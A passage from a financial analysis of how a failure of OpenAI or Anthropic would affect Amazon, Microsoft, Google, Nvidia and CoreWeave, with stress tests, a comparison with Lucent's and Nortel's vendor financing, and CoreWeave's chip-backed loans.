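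Amazon also depends on OpenAI. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two developers, although it includes some contracts at their upper limits. Subtracting Anthropic's minimum leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI. On this estimate, OpenAI makes up 24 per cent of Amazon's backlog, and the two developers together make up 43 per cent. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so Amazon's $138 billion and Microsoft's $250 billion may be less firm than Anthropic's minimums.

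Amazon's backlog has also grown fast, from $496 billion in June (Chen, 2026, *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion*) to $578 billion in September. Amazon signed another agreement with OpenAI during that period but did not give the agreement's size in its results.

### How a developer's valuation enters its investors' profits

A private company's shares have no daily market price. Under US accounting rules, an investor with a small stake can usually keep the shares on its books at their old value until someone pays a different price for similar ones, typically in a funding round. The investor then records the difference as a profit or loss.

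Suppose a company pays $1 billion for a tenth of a developer. Another investor later buys new shares at a price that values the developer at $50 billion. Ignoring the small dilution from the new shares, the company's stake is now worth $5 billion, and it reports a profit of $4 billion without receiving any cash. If the valuation then falls to $20 billion, the company reports a loss of $3 billion, although its stake is still worth $2 billion, twice what it paid.

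These gains can be large. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and in Amazon's accounts the holding was worth $74.2 billion on paper by the end of March 2026, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). The holding consisted of $32 billion in shares and $42.2 billion in notes that convert into shares. Amazon based this value on a February funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. A later round valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

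| Amazon in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $23.9 billion | $27.5 billion | $28.1 billion |
| Pre-tax gain, mainly or entirely from Anthropic | $16.8 billion | $53.4 billion | None reported |
| Net income | $30.3 billion | $62.6 billion | $20.7 billion |

In the second quarter, the gain was almost twice what Amazon earned from its own business. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), analysts at S&P Global, cautioned investors to consider this when judging that quarter's unusually large earnings. In the third quarter, Amazon's net income fell by two-thirds even though its operating income rose. Amazon's profit returned to normal as soon as the gains stopped, so the drop did not require a fall in Anthropic's valuation.

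Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic after March. Adding that and the second-quarter gain to the $74.2 billion gives a book value of about $133 billion at the end of June. This is a rough estimate, because gains on convertible notes can appear on the balance sheet before they appear in reported profits. But it is close to the $135 billion to $160 billion that Nolan gives for the stake at Anthropic's $965 billion valuation.

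If Amazon's stake in Anthropic became worthless, Amazon would have to report a loss of about $133 billion, much more than its $79.5 billion of operating income in the first nine months of 2026. It would probably report a net loss for the year. But Amazon would have put only about $13 billion of cash into Anthropic, all of it before the collapse.

Alphabet gained $99.0 billion in the second quarter on holdings that include SpaceX and Anthropic, then lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Anthropic probably did not cause the loss, because its own accounts show that its convertible notes gained value that quarter. Alphabet's operating income still rose 30 per cent from a year earlier.

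These swings will probably become more frequent now that Anthropic is listed on a stock exchange, because its share price at the end of each quarter will affect its investors' profits. When Anthropic's value fell to $1.4 trillion in the two weeks after its first day of trading, an investor holding 14 per cent of the company lost $49 billion on paper, more than Amazon's operating income for a typical quarter of 2026.

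Microsoft's accounts would change much less. Microsoft uses the equity method, under which an investor with significant influence over a company records its share of the company's profits and losses, not changes in its market value. Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.8 billion of a promised $13 billion by March 2026, according to a passage on bubbles.town about its quarterly filing. It recorded net gains of $5.9 billion on the investment in the nine months to March, after losses of $2.7 billion in the same months a year earlier. These figures imply a book value of about $15 billion, or less if Microsoft recorded losses in other periods. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI is seeking, a 27 per cent stake would be worth about $338 billion.

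Most of the $5.9 billion was a dilution gain. For example, if Microsoft owns 30 per cent of a company with net assets of 10, its share of those assets is 3. If new investors then put in 10 and Microsoft's stake falls to 27 per cent, its share becomes 27 per cent of 20, or 5.4. Microsoft records the increase of 2.4 as a gain even though it owns a smaller percentage of the company.

### One year without the main developer

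A simple stress test assumes that each provider's main developer stops paying for a year, that nobody else rents the capacity, and that the provider's stake becomes worthless. This is harsher than an ordinary Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which the developer would probably keep paying for the computing it used.

The test assumes that Microsoft's revenue and cash flow continue at the September quarter's rate. For Google, it uses four times the quarter's operating income, which is the cautious end of the range.

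| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $40 billion | $11 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Bills already unpaid | $6 billion | Not included | Not included |
| Book value of the stake | $15 billion | $133 billion | $135 billion |
| Annual operating cash flow | $232 billion | $168 billion | $162 billion |
| Lost revenue and unpaid bills, as a share of cash flow | 20 per cent | 7 per cent | 10 per cent |
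| All losses, as a share of cash flow | 26 per cent | 86 per cent | 94 per cent |

Microsoft looks safest in the last row only because its stake has such a low book value. If the stakes are instead valued using company valuations of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and $1.4 trillion for Anthropic, with Amazon's and Google's stakes each taken as 14 per cent, total losses are 165 per cent of annual cash flow for Microsoft, 123 per cent for Amazon and 131 per cent for Google. Losses on the stakes would matter to shareholders, but they would not stop any of the three from paying its landlords and lenders. The row for lost revenue and unpaid bills is a better guide to their ability to pay, and Microsoft has the most to lose in that row.

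The estimates of Amazon's and Google's lost revenue may be too low, because Anthropic can buy more than its required minimum. In the third quarter, Anthropic's entire bill for computing and infrastructure was $9.9 billion, or about $39 billion a year. Even if all of that had gone to one of the two companies, the loss would be about a quarter of that company's operating cash flow.

The test also leaves out the electricity the providers would save, so it overstates the loss. But it covers only one year at roughly today's level of business. The loss would be larger in 2028 or 2029 if the developers' bills rise as planned and the providers have built the data centres to match.

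### Could they use the freed capacity themselves?

If a frontier AI developer had collapsed in late 2026, Amazon would probably have found other customers for the freed capacity quickly. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that as Amazon installed new capacity, customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He had told investors in the summer that even $220 billion of capital spending would not provide enough capacity to meet that year's demand. *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Amazon says its cloud business is sold out into 2028.

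However, some of the "sold out" capacity is sold to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two developers account for 43 per cent of Amazon's backlog, the failure of either would leave Amazon with a lot of spare capacity to sell to other customers. Microsoft has a similar problem because OpenAI provides about 70 per cent of its AI revenue, according to an analysis of its filings in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). On that estimate, Microsoft's other AI customers would have to spend more than three times as much as they do now to replace OpenAI's payments.

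The providers could also run their own AI products on the idle servers. Google is in the best position to do this, because it develops a leading family of models, Gemini, and its Gemini app has a billion users. Microsoft also has its own models, called MAI, and said in July that its Maia 200 chips were already running both MAI and OpenAI models. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several developers, so if one developer closed, some of its customers could switch to another's models without leaving Amazon.

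A provider that takes over a failed developer's servers for its own products can buy fewer new chips, but it doesn't replace the lost rent unless those products bring in more money from users. Suppose Microsoft planned to spend $20 billion on servers for its own AI products and could use the ones OpenAI had rented instead. The $20 billion saved would make up for half of the year's lost revenue from OpenAI, but the chip maker would lose the order.

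The effect on each cloud provider also depends on where the failed developer's customers go. If OpenAI failed and its users moved to Gemini or Claude, Google and Amazon might need more computing capacity while Microsoft was left with idle servers. Microsoft could try to rent those servers to Anthropic, already a customer.

The length of the contracts also gives the providers some protection. In January, an analyst asked Microsoft why its backlog had an average length of only two and a half years when the company spreads the cost of its hardware over six. Managers replied that customers had already booked most of the new chips, and that many of the contracts covered the chips' whole useful life. This is a safer position than that of Oracle, whose leases last much longer than its contract with OpenAI, but the protection still depends on customers being able to pay.

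### Would the three absorb the shock?

The stress test suggests that these companies would absorb one developer's failure. They would lose at most about a fifth of a year's operating cash flow in unpaid bills and missing revenue, and could recover part of it by renting the servers to other customers. Microsoft's operating cash flow exceeded its capital spending by $18.6 billion in the September quarter, so it would have had money left over even without OpenAI's $10 billion.

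Amazon and Google have no such surplus. Amazon had a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion in the year to September, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier, because it spent so heavily on data centres. Without Anthropic's $11 billion, the outflow would have been about $53 billion, and Amazon would have had to draw more on its savings or borrow more. Lenders would probably still provide the money, since the business brings in about $168 billion a year before that spending. But the providers' ability to absorb losses now depends partly on investors' willingness to lend, which could weaken just when a developer failed.

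Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are a poor substitute for cash. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, their shares are together worth nearly $400 billion, almost four times what Anthropic raised in its listing. Selling that many shares quickly would push the price down, especially if Anthropic were in trouble. Both companies have also promised to invest more. In April, Google committed up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depends on Anthropic meeting milestones, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $20 billion beyond the $5 billion it had just paid.

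Owning shares gives the providers some reason to rescue a developer, but less than the size of their stakes suggests. If Google forgave a $10 billion bill, Anthropic's value might rise by $10 billion, but Google's 14 per cent stake would gain only $1.4 billion. Keeping a large customer is the stronger reason to help. PitchBook (2026) observes that Anthropic in turn depends on Amazon and Google, because they are both its largest investors and its largest commercial partners. If either withdrew, Anthropic could lose both capital and business.

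A general fall in demand for AI would hit all three companies at once. If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped paying, Microsoft would lose another $6.7 billion a year from Anthropic, raising its lost revenue and unpaid bills to 23 per cent of operating cash flow. Amazon's loss would rise to 15 per cent, if the $138 billion from OpenAI is spread evenly over ten years. Google's would stay at 10 per cent, counting only its Anthropic contract, though it might also have to pay out on guarantees it has given to data-centre owners.

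Those losses would still be manageable, although new tenants would be much harder to find. Amazon looks more exposed than Google to a wider fall in the price of cloud computing. In the September quarter, cloud services earned 63 per cent of operating income at Amazon and 27 per cent at Google's parent, Alphabet. Much of Amazon's cloud income comes from services that have little to do with AI, so the company would be unlikely to lose most of it.

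In a slump, the three companies would probably protect themselves by spending less on new data centres. If Amazon cut its capital spending from the $220 billion planned for 2026 to the $128 billion it spent in 2025, it would free $92 billion a year, more than twice its recent cash outflow. It could not cut everything at once, because some of the money is already committed. According to Sean, Amazon has $165 billion of leases that have not yet begun, roughly equal to one year of its operating cash flow. Oracle's equivalent leases are nine times its annual cash flow. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's commitments are larger, at $1.08 trillion, and extend beyond 2031.

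The providers could therefore survive the loss of a developer and still pass on much of the damage by cancelling or delaying orders. Chip makers and construction companies would lose that business even if the failed developer had never owed them anything.

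## Chip makers that finance their customers, and what happened when telecom suppliers did the same

Nvidia would lose orders if an AI developer failed, and it has also invested in its customers. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested that sum in the nine months to 25 October 2026, up from $4.95 billion in the same period a year earlier. If demand for AI weakened, Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shares in these companies could fall together. James Kisner, an analyst Osmonbekov interviewed, calls this being "double exposed". Makers of telephone equipment took a similar risk in the late 1990s by lending to their customers, and two of the largest, Lucent and Nortel, never regained their former size.

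### Four ways to finance a customer

A supplier can finance a customer by buying its shares. Suppose a batch of chips sells for 100 and costs 25 to make, a margin close to Nvidia's, but the customer has only 70. If the supplier buys new shares in the customer for 30, the customer can buy the whole batch. The supplier receives 100, spends 25 on making the chips and 30 on the shares, and has 45 left. Without the investment, it would have sold only 70 worth of chips, spent 17.5 on making them, and had 52.5 left. The shares therefore cost it only 7.5, a quarter of their price, and its reported sales are 43 per cent higher.

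The bargain disappears when chips are scarce, because the supplier could have sold the extra chips to another buyer for cash. The shares then cost it the full 30. The shortage of late 2026 is therefore a reason to doubt that Nvidia invests mainly because it lacks buyers, although it may be trying to secure buyers for later years.

A supplier can guarantee its customer's rent, which lets a landlord borrow to build for a tenant with a poor credit rating or none.

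The supplier can also promise to rent capacity that its customer cannot sell. Nvidia (2026) reported $36 billion of such promises to specialist AI clouds at the end of July, and Osmonbekov puts the October figure at $32 billion. The clouds buy Nvidia's systems and may rent them to anyone who pays more, which reduces what Nvidia owes. If a cloud finds other customers for three quarters of its capacity, Nvidia pays about a quarter of what it promised. If the cloud finds none, Nvidia pays the full amount, at a time when it is probably also struggling to sell new chips.

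Finally, a supplier can give its customer warrants, rights to buy the supplier's shares at a fixed price, often close to zero. Warrants work like a discount that the supplier's existing shareholders pay for, because each ends up owning a smaller part of the company.

### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion plan

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (the industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw) and that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into use. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had recently estimated that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. At a gross margin of 75 per cent, the plan would have worked out roughly as follows.

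| | One gigawatt | Ten gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Nvidia's sales | $35 billion | $350 billion |
| Nvidia's cost of making the products | $9 billion | $88 billion |
| Cash left for Nvidia | $16 billion | $162 billion |
| Money needed from everyone else | $40–50 billion | $400–500 billion |

Nvidia would have made a profit even if its OpenAI shares became worthless, as long as other investors and lenders provided the remaining $400 billion to $500 billion. Those investors and lenders would have borne most of the risk.

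But the two companies had signed only a letter of intent, which records what the parties hope to agree on. In its results that November, Nvidia listed the "strategic partnership with OpenAI" among its highlights, while warning investors elsewhere that it might never sign a definitive agreement. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into a larger OpenAI funding round. Huang said the following month that investing the full $100 billion was probably no longer possible, because OpenAI was preparing to go public. Nvidia probably paid the $30 billion in stages, since its balance sheet shows that its holdings of unlisted securities grew by only $21.1 billion between January and April.

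Nvidia's largest exposure to OpenAI is now its guarantee of defined parts of the rent and electricity bills for data centres in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI plans to lease 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity there from SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank. Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026), but the contracts it signed in August 2026 cap its liability at $105 billion. Nvidia has to pay only after certain defaults by the tenant.

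The $105 billion is a maximum, and Nvidia's liability will approach it slowly, if at all. SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases, and each guarantee generally starts with its lease. Nvidia expects the first phase in its financial year 2029, which begins at the end of January 2028. If the phases are equal, each adds about $11.7 billion. If OpenAI raised no new money and defaulted when its cash ran out, around September 2028, Nvidia's liability would probably be closer to $12 billion than to $105 billion. A default in the early 2030s would cost Nvidia far more.

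The effect of a default on Nvidia would also depend on when the payments fell due. Spread evenly over the 20-year leases, the $105 billion would come to $5.25 billion a year, or about four days of Nvidia's recent revenue. If it all fell due at once, it would take about four months of operating profit. In return for this risk, Nvidia gets a campus limited almost entirely to its own AI systems.

The guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia remains liable while OpenAI's ability to pay its rent is in doubt.

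### Signed contracts and letters of intent

Other chip deals announced in late 2025 also range from firm orders to statements of intent.

| Deal | What the companies announced | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 | Up to $100 billion of investment, at least 10 gigawatts | Letter of intent, later replaced |
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | 6 gigawatts, warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares | Signed agreement, with conditions on the warrants |
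| Broadcom and OpenAI, October 2025 | 10 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2029 | Term sheet for the installation |
| Nvidia and Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $10 billion of investment | Signed agreement, with closing conditions |
| Broadcom and Anthropic, disclosed December 2025 | $21 billion of systems built on Google's chips | Orders placed |

Alongside its agreement with Nvidia, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which would run it on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic had relied heavily on chips designed by Google and Amazon, so Nvidia was paying partly to win business from rivals. Nvidia invested again in the private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing. If Anthropic failed, Nvidia could lose what it had paid for these shares and Anthropic's future orders, but the shares would not oblige it to pay anything more.

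AMD's deal works the other way, letting the customer acquire shares in the supplier. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. It gains the right to buy them in stages, from when it has installed one gigawatt of AMD chips until it has installed six. AMD's share price must also pass a series of targets, ending at $600. At $200 a share, close to the price just after the announcement, the full package would be worth $32 billion. If, for illustration, the six gigawatts brought AMD $100 billion of sales, that would amount to a discount of about a third. At $600 a share, the package would be worth $96 billion, almost as much as the assumed sales.

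The warrants don't require AMD to provide cash or guarantee debts. If OpenAI failed halfway through, AMD would lose future orders and perhaps payment for some earlier ones, but the remaining warrants would never vest. OpenAI bears more of the risk. It could sell AMD shares to help pay for AMD chips, but if AMD's share price missed the warrants' targets, OpenAI would lose that source of money, probably when investors were also reluctant to fund it.

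Neither of Broadcom's deals, as announced in 2025, included an investment in the customer. A supplier such as Broadcom that doesn't finance its customers mainly risks going unpaid, being left with parts it bought for cancelled chips, and losing future sales. Custom chips add to that risk, because a chip designed for OpenAI's models is harder to sell to another customer.

According to its accounts, Nvidia had committed by late July 2026 to buying $25 billion of shares in AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, with $18 billion due by the end of January 2027. These commitments were "subject to certain contingencies".

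### Who owes Nvidia money, and what Nvidia might owe

Three direct customers provided 44 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the six months to July 2026, with shares of 16, 15 and 13 per cent. Many direct customers are manufacturers that build the chips into servers and sell them on, so OpenAI can account for a large part of Nvidia's demand without appearing among its biggest customers. The large cloud and internet companies ultimately accounted for about half of sales in the July quarter.

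Unpaid bills were more concentrated, with five direct customers owing Nvidia about $44 billion, or 70 per cent of its $63.1 billion of receivables. Receivables had grown by 55 per cent in three months, while revenue grew by 18 per cent. Tunguz (2026) calculates in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* that customers took an average of 60 days to pay, up from 43 to 46 days in the previous two years. He reads this as a sign that Nvidia is lending more to buyers who cannot pay for their own growth.

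That reading is only partly convincing. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, attributed the increase to longer payment terms for customers with investment-grade ratings, and Nvidia says such customers may get up to a year to pay. These customers are the most likely to pay. Tunguz is more convincing about where the growth comes from. In the July quarter, Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 13 per cent, while sales to specialist AI clouds and other businesses grew by 25 per cent. Many of the buyers in the second group have weaker finances.

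Nvidia's guarantees rose by $9.5 billion between July and October, to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). All but $13 billion of that relates to the Ohio campus. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a larger total of $540 billion, which matches the sum of the guarantees, the $32 billion promised to AI clouds and $390 billion of other commitments. Most of the $390 billion has little to do with helping customers. In July, when the equivalent figure was $366 billion, $279 billion of it was for memory, manufacturing and other supplies. If demand fell, these orders could hurt Nvidia more than its guarantees would,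 because it would have to pay for parts it could not use, although it can cancel or postpone some of the orders.

### Lucent, Nortel and Winstar

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to competition, and new companies raised large sums to build networks. Many had few subscribers and little revenue. Equipment makers competed for their orders by lending them the money to buy the equipment, a practice called vendor financing. The supplier recorded the sale immediately and waited for repayment.

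Lucent, the former equipment division of AT&T, had committed $8.1 billion to customer financing by September 2000, or 24 per cent of its annual sales of $33.8 billion. Customers had not yet drawn all of it. Its Canadian rival Nortel had committed roughly $3 billion, a tenth of its sales, and had lent just under half of that. When investors stopped funding the new telephone companies in 2000 and 2001, dozens went bankrupt. Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans over the next two financial years. Nortel took a charge of about $750 million for unpaid bills and customer loans in the third quarter of 2001 alone.

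Winstar, which offered businesses high-speed connections by radio, was one of Lucent's most important borrowers. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion and to help build its network. By early 2001 Winstar owed Lucent about $700 million and needed to borrow more to pay interest. Lucent refused to lend it about $90 million more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April. It then sued Lucent for $10 billion. That December IDT, a telephone company, bought most of Winstar's business for $42.5 million, a small fraction of what Winstar owed Lucent alone.

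Lucent then had to return, with interest, $188 million that Winstar had repaid in December 2000, more than four months before Winstar failed. A creditor must sometimes return payments it received shortly before a customer's bankruptcy, so that all creditors share the loss. The usual period is 90 days, but it is a year for an insider, meaning someone with close control or influence over the bankrupt company. A bankruptcy court found that Lucent had enough control over Winstar to count as an insider, and that it had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need so that Lucent could meet its own sales targets. An appeals court upheld the main ruling in 2009.

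This rule could matter if OpenAI went bankrupt, because a company that holds at least 20 per cent of the votes in a bankrupt firm automatically counts as an insider. If Microsoft's stake of about 27 per cent carries votes in proportion, other creditors could try to reclaim what OpenAI paid Microsoft in the year before bankruptcy. They would have to show that OpenAI was already insolvent when it made each payment, and the law protects many bills paid on ordinary terms, so Microsoft would probably keep most of the money.

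Lucent lost more from the collapse in orders than from its bad loans. Its net losses in the financial years 2001 and 2002 came to about $28 billion, eight times what it set aside for customers who did not pay. Annual sales in the businesses it kept after splitting off two divisions fell 71 per cent, from $28.9 billion in 2000 to $8.5 billion in 2003. Healthy telephone companies had cut their spending too. Jorion and Zhang found in later bankruptcies that losing a customer's future business can cost a supplier more than the customer's unpaid bills.

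Lucent reported its first annual profit after the crash in 2004, but its sales barely grew, and in 2006 it merged with its French competitor Alcatel. Nortel's sales fell by about two thirds between 2000 and 2002, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Cisco, which made equipment for internet networks, recovered much faster. It had also financed customers, and in 2001 it wrote off about $2.2 billion of parts and products it could no longer sell. But it had around $18 billion of cash and investments and no long-term debt. Its sales passed their 2001 level in 2005, although its shares did not regain their March 2000 peak until December 2025.

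### Does Nvidia resemble Lucent?

The comparison below scales Nvidia's October quarter up to a full year. Nvidia's financing here means its guarantees and its promises to rent capacity, not the shares it has bought.

| | Lucent, September 2000 | Nvidia, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $33.8 billion | $463 billion |
| Annual net profit | $1.2 billion | $261 billion |
| Cash | About $1.5 billion | $56.6 billion, including debt securities (July) |
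| Promised financing | $8.1 billion | $150 billion |
| Financing as a share of sales | 24 per cent | 32 per cent, or 10 per cent without the Ohio campus |
| Profit needed to cover it | More than six years | About seven months |
| Use of the equipment | Most of the new fibre lay idle | Customers want more than suppliers can provide |
| Useful life | Decades for fibre, much less for electronics | A few years |

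Nvidia's financing is larger than Lucent's relative to sales only if the Ohio guarantee is counted in full, most of which won't take effect for years. Relative to profit, Nvidia's financing is far smaller. Lucent also earned only about 40 cents of gross profit per dollar of sales, so if it lent a customer the full price of equipment and was never repaid, it lost about 60 cents per dollar in manufacturing costs. Nvidia would lose about 25 cents per dollar in the same situation.

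Customers also use AI chips far more than they used the telecom networks of 2001, when by some estimates less than 5 per cent of American long-distance fibre carried any traffic. This is the best reason to reject the comparison, but heavy use doesn't show that customers pay enough to cover the cost of the computing. OpenAI's losses still exceed its revenue, so investors are paying for much of the computing its customers use. If investors stopped, OpenAI would have to raise prices or ration its services, and customers would use less.

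The speed of obsolescence affects lenders and suppliers differently. Idle fibre stayed usable for years while internet traffic caught up, and later owners bought it cheaply and used it. Chips left idle for three years lose much of their value as newer designs appear, which hurts anyone who lent against them. But this would later help Nvidia, because returning customers would need new chips, whereas telephone companies could grow for years after 2001 on equipment they already had.

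Nvidia could probably survive a fall in sales as severe as Lucent's. If its annual sales fell by 70 per cent from the October rate, to $139 billion, it would earn $104 billion of gross profit at its current margin, or $67 billion after its present operating expenses of $37 billion. It would need about $35 billion of supplies for that year's sales, but by July it had committed to buy $87 billion in the year to January 2028. If it had to buy and write off the extra $52 billion of supplies, it would still make about $15 billion.

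Chip prices would probably fall too. If Nvidia had to sell the same products for 25% less, the $15 billion profit would become a loss of about $20 billion, before any payments to landlords or AI clouds. Nvidia had $33.4 billion of debt in July, but little of it was due soon, and it had more than enough cash to cover such a loss for a year or two, so it looks much more like Cisco than Lucent on these figures.

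Nvidia is strong enough to keep supporting its customers through a short slump, but it does not have to make them new promises. Kress told analysts in November that Nvidia examines each data-centre project closely before helping to finance it, and called returning money to shareholders a "super top priority". Winstar failed within weeks after Lucent refused to lend it more. A specialist AI cloud that can borrow only because Nvidia has promised to rent its spare capacity could face the same problem when it needs its next loan, even if Nvidia keeps all its existing promises.

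## CoreWeave, data-centre owners and the lenders behind them

CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud, would be in more danger than Oracle or Nvidia if a big customer stopped paying, because it has no older business to fall back on. In *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026), Dina reported that its revenue reached $3.66 billion in the three months to September 2026, up 168 per cent in a year, but quoted an analyst who called it "a structurally challenged business". Its net interest expense for the quarter was $846 million, or 23 cents per dollar of revenue, and it lost $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026, almost three times the revenue it expects.

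OpenAI signed three contracts with CoreWeave in 2025, worth up to $22.4 billion in total, and received $350 million of CoreWeave shares as part of the first. Meta signed a contract worth up to $14.2 billion that September. These deals made CoreWeave less dependent on any one company. Its largest customer's share of its backlog fell from about 85 per cent at the start of 2025 to no more than about 35 per cent by the autumn, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*.

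CoreWeave's backlog has since grown to about $132.5 billion. If OpenAI has signed no further contracts, it accounts for at most 17 per cent of that, a much smaller share than at Oracle. Spread over five years, however, its contracts would bring in about $4.5 billion a year, almost a third of CoreWeave's annualised third-quarter revenue.

### What CoreWeave owes

*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) separates the loans tied to individual customer deals from the parent company's debts.

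| Debt, 30 September 2026 | Amount | Where the money to repay it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Three oldest chip loans | $6.4 billion | The customer contracts behind each loan |
| Four newest chip loans | $11.2 billion | The customer contracts behind each loan |
| Notes and convertible notes added in 2026 | $14.5 billion | The parent company |
| Credit from suppliers | $6.9 billion | The parent company |
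| Bank credit line | $1.2 billion | The parent company |

These debts come to about $40 billion, and CoreWeave also has notes from earlier years. It must repay $11.0 billion of principal in 2027, up from the $6.2 billion it expected three months earlier. Interest at the third quarter's rate would add $3.4 billion. The total of $14.4 billion is about a year of revenue at CoreWeave's present rate, before it pays for electricity, buildings or staff. CoreWeave therefore needs rapid growth, new loans or advance payments from customers even if nobody defaults.

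CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. It also said it would not issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates. But customers who pay early will owe less in later years, when CoreWeave may already have spent the money.

### How a loan secured on chips works

CoreWeave's chip loans are delayed draw term loans, which means it borrows in stages as the equipment arrives.

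1. CoreWeave signs a four-year contract with a developer for 45 a year and places the contract in a special-purpose vehicle.
2. The vehicle buys chips for 100, using 80 from a lender and 20 from CoreWeave.
3. The developer pays its 45 a year into the vehicle's account, over which the lender has rights.
4. The vehicle spends 10 on electricity, space and other running costs, then pays the lender 25 in interest and principal.
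5. CoreWeave receives the last 10, which it can use to pay its own noteholders or to start another deal.

The chip lender is therefore paid before anyone who lent to the parent. If the developer's payments fall from 45 to 35, the lender still gets its 25, but CoreWeave gets nothing from the deal.

Under CoreWeave's agreements, lenders finance 60 to 90 per cent of the equipment and charge 2.25 to 13 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark US interest rate. The highest margin and the lowest share apply to loans classed as below investment grade. On $1 billion of debt, the difference between the lowest and highest margins is $107.5 million a year in interest.

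Other lenders structure their loans the same way. Trinity Capital takes both the chips and multi-year customer contracts as security, and its borrowers repay the whole loan in instalments over its term, according to Creditflux's *Debt options proliferate as lenders back data centres*. Steady repayment matters because the chips lose value every year.

Two of CoreWeave's older loans tie repayments to the contracts that back them. The cash expected from the contracts must be at least 1.4 times the remaining interest and principal. For example, $140 million of expected cash can support $100 million of payments. If the expected cash falls to $112 million, it can support only $80 million, so the vehicle that took out the loan has to repay some of it early.

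A clause in one of these loans, DDTL 2.1, makes it expensive for CoreWeave to help a struggling customer. If CoreWeave agrees to a lower price or a shorter contract, the repayments cannot fall below the original schedule unless the lenders consent. If the developer in the example persuades CoreWeave to cut the price from 45 to 30, the vehicle has 20 left after running costs but still owes the lender 25. CoreWeave loses the 10 it used to receive and has to add 5, so it bears the entire cut of 15. The four newest loans also have repayment schedules that the lenders set at signing. CoreWeave would therefore have less room than Microsoft or Amazon to agree if OpenAI asked for easier terms.

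### When the lender can demand everything

A lender can normally demand immediate repayment of the whole loan after an event of default. The usual events are a missed payment, the borrower's bankruptcy, a coverage ratio below an agreed minimum, and a broken promise about how the borrower will use the money. Losing the main customer's contract often has the same effect if the borrower cannot replace it within a set time.

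If the developer in the example failed after two years, the vehicle would still owe 40 in principal and could not pay it from one year's income. The lender could then take the chips and either sell them or rent them to a new tenant. If that raised only 15, the lender would be 25 short.

CoreWeave has guaranteed all its chip loans except DDTL 4.0 and the debts of one of the two borrowers under DDTL 3.0. Under a full guarantee, the lender could claim the missing 25 from the parent. The parent might then default on its own notes, and its noteholders would lose money because of a contract they had no claim on. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43 to 62 per cent of the principal due in 2027 is already owed outside the chip loans. The parent must therefore find $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion before it pays out on any guarantee.

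Lenders do not always use these rights. CoreWeave broke some terms of a $7.6 billion loan in 2024 without missing a payment, and lenders led by the investment firm Blackstone waived the breaches. At the end of 2025, after a builder delivered data centres late, CoreWeave's lenders loosened some tests in another loan. In both cases customers still wanted the computing, so the lenders could expect full repayment if they waited. They would have less reason to wait if the customer had collapsed.

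### How Nvidia's and Google's guarantees move the risk

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed that until April 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion, or just under $1 billion a year if spread evenly, which is about a fifth of what CoreWeave would lose without OpenAI. Nvidia's promises to all specialist AI clouds are now several times larger, so it may have promised CoreWeave more. In 2026 it invested another $2 billion in CoreWeave's shares.

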